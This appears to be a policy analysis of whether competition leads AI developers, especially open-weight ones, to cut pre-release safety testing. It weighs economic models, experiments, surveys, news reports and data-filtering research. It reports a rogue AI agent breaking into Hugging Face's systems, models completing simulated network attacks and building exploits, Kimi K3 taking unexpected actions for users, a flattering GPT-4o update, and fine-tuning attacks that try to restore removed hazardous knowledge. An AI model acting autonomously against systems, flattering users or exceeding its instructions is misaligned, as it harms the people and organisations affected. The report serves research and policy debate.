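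The firm stops much earlier because it bears a tenth of the harm but the whole cost of its own delay. A second week of testing would save it only 4.8 and cost 5. When rivalry raises the weekly cost to 12, even the first week isn't worth it, since it saves the firm only 7.9. A firm that bears less than a twentieth of the harm would skip testing even at the lower cost. A firm's share could easily be that small with open weights, because victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular model.

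This result depends heavily on the assumption that society loses no more from delay than the firm does. A week's delay also keeps the model from researchers, small businesses and people who defend computer systems. If those losses came to 50 a week, society's best delay for open weights would fall from 6.0 weeks to 1.4, the same delay the firm chose when it lost 5 a week. The firm would bear a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the losses from delay, so it would weigh them as society does. At 100 a week or more, immediate release would be best for everyone.

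Firms therefore test too little only when they give the cost of delay more weight, relative to the harm, than society does. Rivalry tends to make them do so, because a customer who moves to an equally good rival is a loss to the firm but hardly a loss to society. Even if delay costs society 50 a week, the firm whose weekly cost has risen to 12 does no testing when it should test for 1.4 weeks.

If better tools or more testers doubled k to 1, society's best delay for open weights (with c back at 5) would fall from 6.0 weeks to 3.7, and the chance of a surviving flaw would fall to 0.5%. The firm under strong rivalry would test for about half a week instead of not at all. Safety work during training would lower p₀ and shorten the best delay further. A rival's release of a similar model would also shorten the delay, because a second model would then add less harm.

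The model leaves out flaws that no amount of testing would find, and the option of never releasing. With open weights and six weeks of testing, the testing and the remaining harm together cost society 40, so an AI model that brings less benefit than that should not be released.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about delay from a far more detailed model, in which a developer can give a new AI model to defenders of computer systems some weeks before attackers get it. The developer weighs the defenders' gain against a fixed cost for each week it holds back the public release. As that cost rises, the best head start shrinks in steps, even though the developer counts the defenders' gain in full. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start in the model is 24 weeks. That figure is much less certain than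 the direction of the effect, because it relies on an assumed cost of delay and on abilities that Landolt and colleagues estimated by asking a panel of AI-simulated experts.

### What could make firms wait longer

In the worked model, firms wait longer if they bear more of the harm or lose less by waiting. Reputation is one market force that already works in that direction, since customers can punish a company for a bad product. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* describes how users penalise software vendors that are slow to fix security flaws, so competition may improve quality. But this rewards fast repair after release, which an open-weight developer can't promise. Customers find it harder to judge how carefully a developer tested before release, because they rarely see the flaws that testing removed.

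Some customers pay for reliability. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies often need documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold liable, and Taboga argues that a file of weights provides none of these. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 in which closed models processed about 80% of tokens, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The later shift towards cheaper models suggests that many buyers will give up that assurance if they save enough money. Lindy, a startup Taboga mentions, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

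Demand for reliability motivates open-weight developers less than hosted ones. A hospital that wants guarantees for an open model can buy them from the company that hosts it, and the developer may receive none of that money. The developer still benefits from making its model reliable if hosts refuse to carry unreliable models, or if hospitals and banks choose the developer's own paid service. Moonshot has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and a bank would have good reason to ask about that before signing a contract.

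Customers mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves, so they have less reason to pay for a model that is hard to use for fraud, whose victims are usually other people. Liability could give the developer a reason to protect those victims by raising s, the share of the harm it bears. In the worked model, a firm whose delay costs 12 a week starts testing once it bears more than 12% of the harm, and at 24% it waits 1.4 weeks. To make it wait the full 6.0 weeks, a court would have to charge it 2.4 times the harm it caused. Liability on that scale is hard to imagine, so a longer wait would also require less pressure from rivals to release.

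## Evidence that competition makes releases less careful

Economic models explain why a developer with rivals might test too little, but they can't show that real developers do. The best evidence would come from comparing how long a developer tests when a rival is about to release a similar model and when none is. As Bengio and colleagues note, policymakers have little information about how developers test their models. Outsiders can therefore rarely make that comparison, and the available evidence is less direct.

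### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers online and paired them. Each player acted as a company racing the other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. Against an opponent who chose Safe, it paid 2.4 units of game money and Safe paid 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, after nine rounds on average. The player who had moved further won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

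Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often. The researchers added the 10% group later.

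The game's payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, 9 for the rounds and 50 for half the prize. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10%, so the player's expected earnings rise to about 99. When the maximum is 60%, they rise to about 103. Playing a single Unsafe round was therefore almost equally profitable in both groups, as long as the opponent didn't do the same.

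After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Most clearly, players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.9. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

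The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as associations, not causes. They found the patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

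Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much more carefully people would behave without one. The players also bore all the risk themselves, whereas a company that publishes a harmful open-weight model mostly endangers other people. Selfish players would presumably take more risks if strangers bore the harm. But some people who gamble with their own money would hesitate to gamble with a stranger's, and companies also have to consider lawsuits and bad publicity. A game with only private risk can't show which effect is stronger. The loser in the game also never suffers a setback, whereas the second-best open-weight model can still do plenty of harm.

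The opponent effect may also be weaker among real developers. Players saw each other's last move, but a developer usually sees only when a rival releases a model, not how much testing the rival skipped. The experiment still makes it more plausible that competitors copy the corner-cutting they can see.

### What experts think

Experts rank competition among the most serious risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read a summary of everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they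 thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of a list of 24 risks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and organisations carried on as they were, and a 7% chance if they took pragmatic and cost-effective precautions. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, so experts seem to think that such precautions would reduce the risk from racing by a larger proportion.

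The survey can't show whether racing makes developers careless, because its definition of the risk assumed that it does. The definition was that developers and states compete to build and deploy AI quickly, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts then estimated how much harm such a race would do. The definition also covers hosted models and military competition, so the score is weak evidence about open release in particular.

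The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five picked most often.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, describe the same conflict between speed and safety as the economic models do. They add that a country may hesitate to impose safety measures if it thinks other countries won't. They say only that companies "may" face this trade-off, and they don't estimate how much it has reduced testing.

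Several leading developers have adopted voluntary safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. Researchers also don't know how far companies keep their voluntary commitments, or what stops them when they don't, so they can't say how often competition is the reason.

### Short tests, missing reports and resignations

The best-known case of hurried testing concerns OpenAI's hosted models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company now allowed days for safety tests that had once taken months. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

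*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter, so its claim that testing became shorter has reasonable support, even though the tester it quotes is anonymous. The same sources said that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. Those details matter because a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one, since better tools can speed up the work and a minor update needs less testing than a new generation of models.

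The evidence that competition caused the cuts is weaker. The news reports connect them to OpenAI's rivalry with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. That explanation is sensible, but ambitious managers or impatient investors can also make a company hurry. It is also unclear whether competition led OpenAI to launch the flattering GPT-4o update two weeks later despite some testers' doubts, because the company's account doesn't attribute the mistake to competition.

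In the same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models with open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, which doesn't commit the company to publishing one. Meta may have done the assessment privately. Haste could explain the lack of a public report, but Meta may never have planned to write one.

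Some companies have also changed their policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, says that Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. Voss's account is more relevant than most because it names competition as the cause, but it is secondhand and comes from a small news site. A weaker policy also doesn't show that any particular release was careless.

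In autumn 2026, a safety employee who had recently left OpenAI said that the company's fast pace and focus on rapid development made failures more likely, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). Someone who worked on safety there is well placed to judge the pace, but people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. The complaint also doesn't establish that competition caused the fast pace.

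Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American AI institutes tested its hacking abilities and reported on 23 July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to break into systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network by itself, although the network had no active defenders. Moonshot published the weights a few days later (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*).

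Moonshot had a strong commercial reason to keep to its schedule after a public warning, but it could have made the same decision without any competitors. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Training K3 to refuse more requests would also have achieved little once the weights were public. The stronger criticism is that Moonshot released the weights eleven days after the hosted launch, which left little time to act on anything outside testers found. K3 was also better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this area, so the release did make a more capable hacking model available to download.

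### What open-weight developers publish about safety

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten popular open-weight model families released in 2025, one from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads. They looked for safety measures that are especially important for open-weight models. The most common was choosing or filtering training data to keep out harmful material.

| What the documentation says about selecting data for safety | Models |
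|---|---|
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 (Z.ai), EXAONE-Deep (LG), Llada-8B |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |

Other measures were much rarer. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do with its model after tampering with it, and described those tests in a separate paper. None of the ten described training to make tampering harder, releasing the model in stages, or ways to trace modified copies.

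Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it. They also exclude the separate filter models published by Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, which help people who want to use a model safely. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what outsiders can check, but weaker evidence of what developers did.

Larger surveys of model cards, the documents that describe a model and its limits, show a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that technical categories appeared in over 90% of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related words in the cards of open-weight models. The count depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Meta and Google used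 such words more often than Alibaba's Qwen team did.

Word counts are a crude measure, because a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" adds to the total just as a test result does. Meta scored high, yet it failed to publish an assessment of Llama 4. The amount a company publishes is also a poor guide to how long it tested. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, a hosted model, had the most extensive safety evaluations of the leading models it reviewed, only months after the reports of rushed testing.

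Özcan and colleagues show how widely developers' standards can differ. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its hosted model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July, was free to download. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check. Mistral, the leading French developer, had published a framework for filtering users' requests but no further tests of dangerous abilities.

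Outside auditors can fill some of these gaps, though often too late to affect the release. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 for honesty, misaligned behaviour, resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and dangerous knowledge. It appeared on 10 August, two weeks after the planned release date for the weights. The audit usefully compared Moonshot's own service with the published weights running on another company's servers. But Moonshot's service had both a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the other setup had neither, so a difference in results wouldn't show how much protection the filter gave.

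### Haste, cost, rules or belief

The study of safety-related words found that a developer's cards resemble one another. If haste were the main reason for thin safety reporting, the cards should vary from release to release, with the thinnest accompanying the most hurried models. Their similarity looks more like company habit than a series of last-minute cuts. Haste could still shape that habit, since a company that is always racing may never develop thorough procedures. But haste hardly explains the thin reporting on Llada-8B, a small model from a university research group with little market share to lose.

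Cost probably matters for small developers, because testing whether safeguards resist tampering requires specialists and computing power. But Alibaba, Google and Microsoft could easily afford such tests, and their documentation doesn't mention any. For them, the problem is more likely that the tests bring little commercial reward. Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop safeguards that a determined user can eventually undo.

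In the table, all five American developers reported selecting data for safety, but only one of the five from China and South Korea did. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 rules for generative AI focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and give less attention to testing for unexpected abilities. Chinese developers may therefore concentrate on the areas their regulator emphasizes. Law can't explain the American record in the same way, because the United States had no binding rules for open-weight models. Four of the five American developers also reported no tampering tests, so that gap isn't specific to Chinese developers.

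Some developers may also believe that early release is safer because public scrutiny may reveal more problems than a company's own tests, which Özcan and colleagues list among the motives for openness. A developer who believes this would test less before release even if it had no rivals. Others may think their models add too little danger to justify expensive tests, a view that is reasonable for a small model but riskier for one near the frontier.

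Haste therefore better explains why a company that used to test for longer, as OpenAI did, cut its testing than why most developers have never reported taking certain measures. Low rewards, weak rules and immature methods probably matter more in the second case. Competition still contributes, because a developer has even less reason to pay for an unrewarded test when its rivals don't.

### Companies that rush and companies that wait

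The strongest case of shortened testing involves hosted models, so pressure to release quickly isn't limited to open-weight developers. This makes competition a more plausible general cause and undermines any claim that publishing weights is what makes companies rush.

Some developers have waited despite the pressure. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety concerns. Özcan and colleagues thought the decision might set a precedent for testing open-weight models before release. The model, later released as gpt-oss, was the only one in Casper and colleagues' comparison with published tampering tests. OpenAI could wait more easily than most developers because it earns its money from hosted models. But Z.ai, which depends far more on its newest model, also delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 in 2026.

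OpenAI has slowed its hosted models as well. In August 2026 it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its coming Astra model might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that new safeguards were guiding the pace of development. Voss reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run of that kind and cut off some business customers mid-task. In late September it abandoned a release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

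Another delay is weaker evidence of OpenAI's own caution, because the US government asked for it. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually and to let officials approve access customer by customer.

These decisions show that competition does not always defeat caution, but competition could still make releases less careful. A company may stop a model that alarms its own testers and still allow too little time to test its ordinary models, and a short test is less likely to find a reason for alarm. The cancelled release also came more than a year after the reports of rushed testing. Models had become much better at hacking by then, so OpenAI may have grown more careful as the possible harm became harder to ignore.

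## The case for releasing early and openly

The reasons to publish a model's weights at all are different from the reasons to publish them this month instead of next. A developer could accept every argument for openness and still spend six more weeks on testing.

### People who lose from delay

Some people can't use a hosted model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, opens its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) with several examples. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

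Small firms have other reasons to want the weights. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, note that the provider of a hosted model can change or remove it without warning, which can break products that depend on it. A law firm that runs a model on its own machines also doesn't have to send confidential files to anyone. But a model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, yet open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers named the cost of infrastructure and computing more often than any other obstacle.

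These are good reasons to publish weights but weaker reasons to hurry. Delay does deprive society of some benefit, and the worked model of testing time includes that loss. But if a developer tested every model for four extra weeks, its users would stay four weeks behind where they could have been, rather than falling further behind with each release, and they could use the previous model while they waited. Delay does the most harm when there is no earlier model to fall back on, as with a language that no existing model handles. Models for such uses are often small and specialised, so they probably need less testing for dangerous abilities.

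### Control of AI in a few hands

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports this view in a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Everyone can use a public good without leaving less of it for others, which is nearly true of a file of model weights.

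Ben Brooks, who writes on AI policy, makes a similar argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). If useful software comes to require the most capable models, and developers publish only weaker ones, businesses and public agencies will have to rent an essential tool from a handful of companies, a situation Brooks calls "digital feudalism". Customers couldn't inspect the model for hidden faults or adapt it freely, and they would have to trust the provider's promises about privacy.

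Users of hosted models can lose access to them by government order. In June 2026, Anthropic took some of its models offline to comply with a US government directive, although it argued that the security concerns didn't justify the restrictions, according to the news agency UNB. The directive could not have switched off private copies of an open-weight model. Critics warned that the directive could weaken American cyber defences. In August, senators asked the administration what public process and standards it uses to decide when to restrict a model (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

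Open weights spread the use of a model more widely than the ability to make one. Brooks concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build the most capable models, and that they may share them only for a time. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, Kelkar (2026) argues that open-source software promised freedom to computer users but mostly freed developers. Publishing weights still limits a company's power, because the company can't stop other firms from hosting the model more cheaply.

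Seger also accepts a limit on openness. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which Seger co-wrote, lists decentralised control among the benefits of open release but argues that some future models may be too dangerous to open, "at least not initially". This is compatible with the worry about power, because a few weeks of testing is unlikely to entrench a monopoly, though a permanent gap between open and hosted models might. Brooks objects mainly to the permanent gap, and would accept a rule requiring developers of the most capable models to obtain outside evaluations before release and share the findings with government institutes.

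### What defenders and researchers do with weights

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models. This required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company.

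The intruder was a rogue agent built with OpenAI's technology. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that American restrictions on security work will drive customers to Chinese models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

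Defenders can also get help without open weights. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published through Anthropic. The researchers criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but grant that it can help defenders too. Early-access programmes suit planned searches for flaws, but they are less useful to a company that hasn't enrolled and suddenly discovers an intruder. Hugging Face concluded from its own experience that defenders should have a capable model ready before an incident, and added that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

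Defenders' need for access is a reason to release quickly when attackers already have an ability that defenders lack, because each week of delay leaves the defenders exposed. But publishing the weights also gives that ability to attackers who didn't have it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the original flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases and cost about $1,000 in computing. Brooks's judgement in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages predates this evidence and is now out of date for hacking.

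How much damage follows is less clear. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights that April. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, largely stands by this view, though Lambert admits to being nervous about it. Early release probably helps defenders on balance if most serious attackers already have equally good models. If they don't, defenders gain more from getting access first.

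Researchers also need weights because they have to change them. A common way to train a language model to give answers people prefer is to use a second model that learns to predict those preferences and scores the language model's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, needs no scoring model. Researchers take pairs of answers to the same question and adjust the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to an unchanged copy of the model. Users of hosted models can rarely see all the probabilities this requires. Eiras and colleagues credit open models with making breakthroughs such as DPO possible. Research on tampering also depends on weights that outsiders can modify.

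DPO would have been just as useful if its inventors had received their models a month later. Speed matters more for research on the newest abilities, since a weakness found in an old model may not exist in its successor. Developers could meet some of the need for early access by giving the weights to selected researchers first, though developers might leave out their critics.

### Whether many eyes can fix a model

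Supporters of open release often compare it with open-source software, where many people can look for faults. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers signed by 25 companies and groups, argues that open-source software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". In software, someone who finds a faulty line of code proposes a correction, others check it, the maintainers publish a new version, and users install it.

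A large model's weights are hard to interpret. There are billions of them, and nobody can point to the one that makes the model give bad medical advice. Outsiders mostly have to test the model on many inputs. They can also study its internal calculations, but both methods could miss a fault that appears only after a rare phrase. Details of the training data would help, but Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information that the strict definition of open source requires.

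Checking a correction is also harder for a model than for ordinary software. Programmers can read a changed line of code, but further training can alter numbers throughout a model, so reviewers have to test it again to see whether the correction damaged anything else. The developer then can't deliver the corrected version to every copy. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) count this as a net disadvantage of open models in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, although they favour open release overall.

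The Firefox experiment shows that even ordinary open-source software has trouble getting fixes to users in time. Anyone could read Mozilla's corrected code, and for a while that helped attackers more than users who were waiting for the update.

The comparison with open-source software holds better for finding faults than for removing them. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and others can repeat the tests because the released weights don't change. But outside testing for dangerous faults is most useful before the weights become public, which favours giving outside testers early access over publishing quickly.

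### If careful developers wait

The letter does not mention China, but much of the American debate concerns it. Hedlin argues that if the United States abandoned open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread even further because they are cheap and easy to customise. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also defended open weights after meeting senators in July 2026, telling reporters that "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). On a podcast from Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, Brooks raised the possibility that China would use open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology.

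Some evidence supports both parts of Hedlin's argument. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. On safeguards, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, although it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

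This argument supports releasing early, because businesses that build on one family of models may be slow to switch. But a safer American model would mainly attract people who don't want to do harm. A criminal could still download GLM-5.2, so the American release wouldn't reduce the supply of dangerous models. It would add to the risk if it were more capable than the models already available.

Competing on safety also takes time. Hedlin wants American developers to find better ways to remove dangerous abilities and to build safeguards that users can't easily strip out, and a rushed release would contain neither. The largest American companies have time for this work because of their lead, which Barry measured against GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. One of them could spend several months preparing an open-weight version of its hosted model and still roughly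 match its Chinese rivals. A startup without that lead would lose much more by waiting.

Every developer can say that its competitors won't wait, and if they all assume this, none of them will. The assumption is sometimes wrong. Z.ai, for example, initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

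Hedlin proposes paying for better open models instead of just releasing them faster. The US government would commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. It would also favour secure open models in some of its purchasing. Developers of leading hosted models would consider selling others the right to train on their models' outputs. Hedlin adds that China might be more willing to agree to safety standards if both countries had advanced open-weight models covered by them. The payments could encourage developers to take care, but if the safety standards were easy to meet, the payments would give developers another reason to rush to finish first.

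### Companies that gain from fear of open models

Companies that sell hosted models benefit when governments restrict open ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng complaining that firms that don't want to compete with open source are trying to persuade policymakers that large models need licences. Brooks explains that a company that controls access to its model can handle licensing, export controls and liability for misuse much more easily than one whose weights are already on other people's computers.

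There are signs of this conflict of interest. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that those two companies and Google had not signed the open letter and would gain most from a crackdown. The software blogger Tom Bedor, in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (2026), calls the would-be gatekeepers "toll collectors". OpenAI is only a partial example, because it has published weights of its own and, Fortune (2026) reports, appeared on a later, longer list of signatories.

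The other side has interests too. Nvidia sells chips, and The Straits Times points out that cheaper models could leave customers with more money to spend on hardware. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to check it. Anthropic's warnings about Chinese models therefore deserve more scrutiny than the same findings from AISI or CAISI, which don't sell models. CAISI does, however, belong to a government that is competing with China.

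Doubts about motives are a reason for independent testing and for rules that don't favour hosted models merely for being hosted, but not for publishing untested weights sooner. Nvidia's own Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies promoting open models for security, calls for "rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation" alongside openness, according to Semafor.

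## Building safety into the model during training

The paper *Position* (2026) sorts methods for controlling models' abilities into three layers: the data a model learns from, the training, and the software around the finished model. Publishing the weights removes the third layer from the developer's control, so safety depends more on the first two.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that much of the work of reducing risk has to move to before and during training. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.ai. The framework ranks data filtering among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. Someone could still teach the model that ability, so the value of filtering depends on how much work that takes.

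### Filtering a hazard out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Data filtering removes hazardous documents from that collection before pretraining begins. In the most detailed public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on filtered data.

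The researchers first chose a hazard, biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. To keep the research safe, they used published and fairly harmless facts about related subjects as a proxy, such as how scientists modify viruses. The facts came from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test accompanied by 24,453 scientific documents.

The researchers then had a language model extract key terms from those documents, and a simple program searched the training data for them. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this screen, which didn't need specialised chips.

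Many of the remaining documents were harmless, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in gardening advice. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely each flagged document was to be hazardous, and removed those that scored above a set threshold. The classifier needed an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

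O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They also trained an unfiltered model with the same design on the same amount of text, so that any difference in knowledge would come from the filter.

The main experiments erred on the side of removing too much. For most of the training, both filtered models were trained without any document flagged by the key terms, about 8.4% of the total, and the classifier was not used to restore any of them. Only one model used the classifier, in a short final stage with more scientific text, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

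A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did about as well as the twin on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

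### How much further training filtered models resist

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which the researchers acknowledge isn't much in absolute terms. They suggest that good training material may be the larger obstacle, since WMDP's documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Casper and colleagues are less sure that a shortage of data would hold attackers back. Filtering probably hinders people with little money or expertise the most, and a well-funded laboratory much less.

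A filtered model can also use dangerous material that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when a question came with the relevant summary. A user could get a similar effect by connecting the model to a search engine.

This weakness matters less when the material is easy to find, because the user could read it themselves. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

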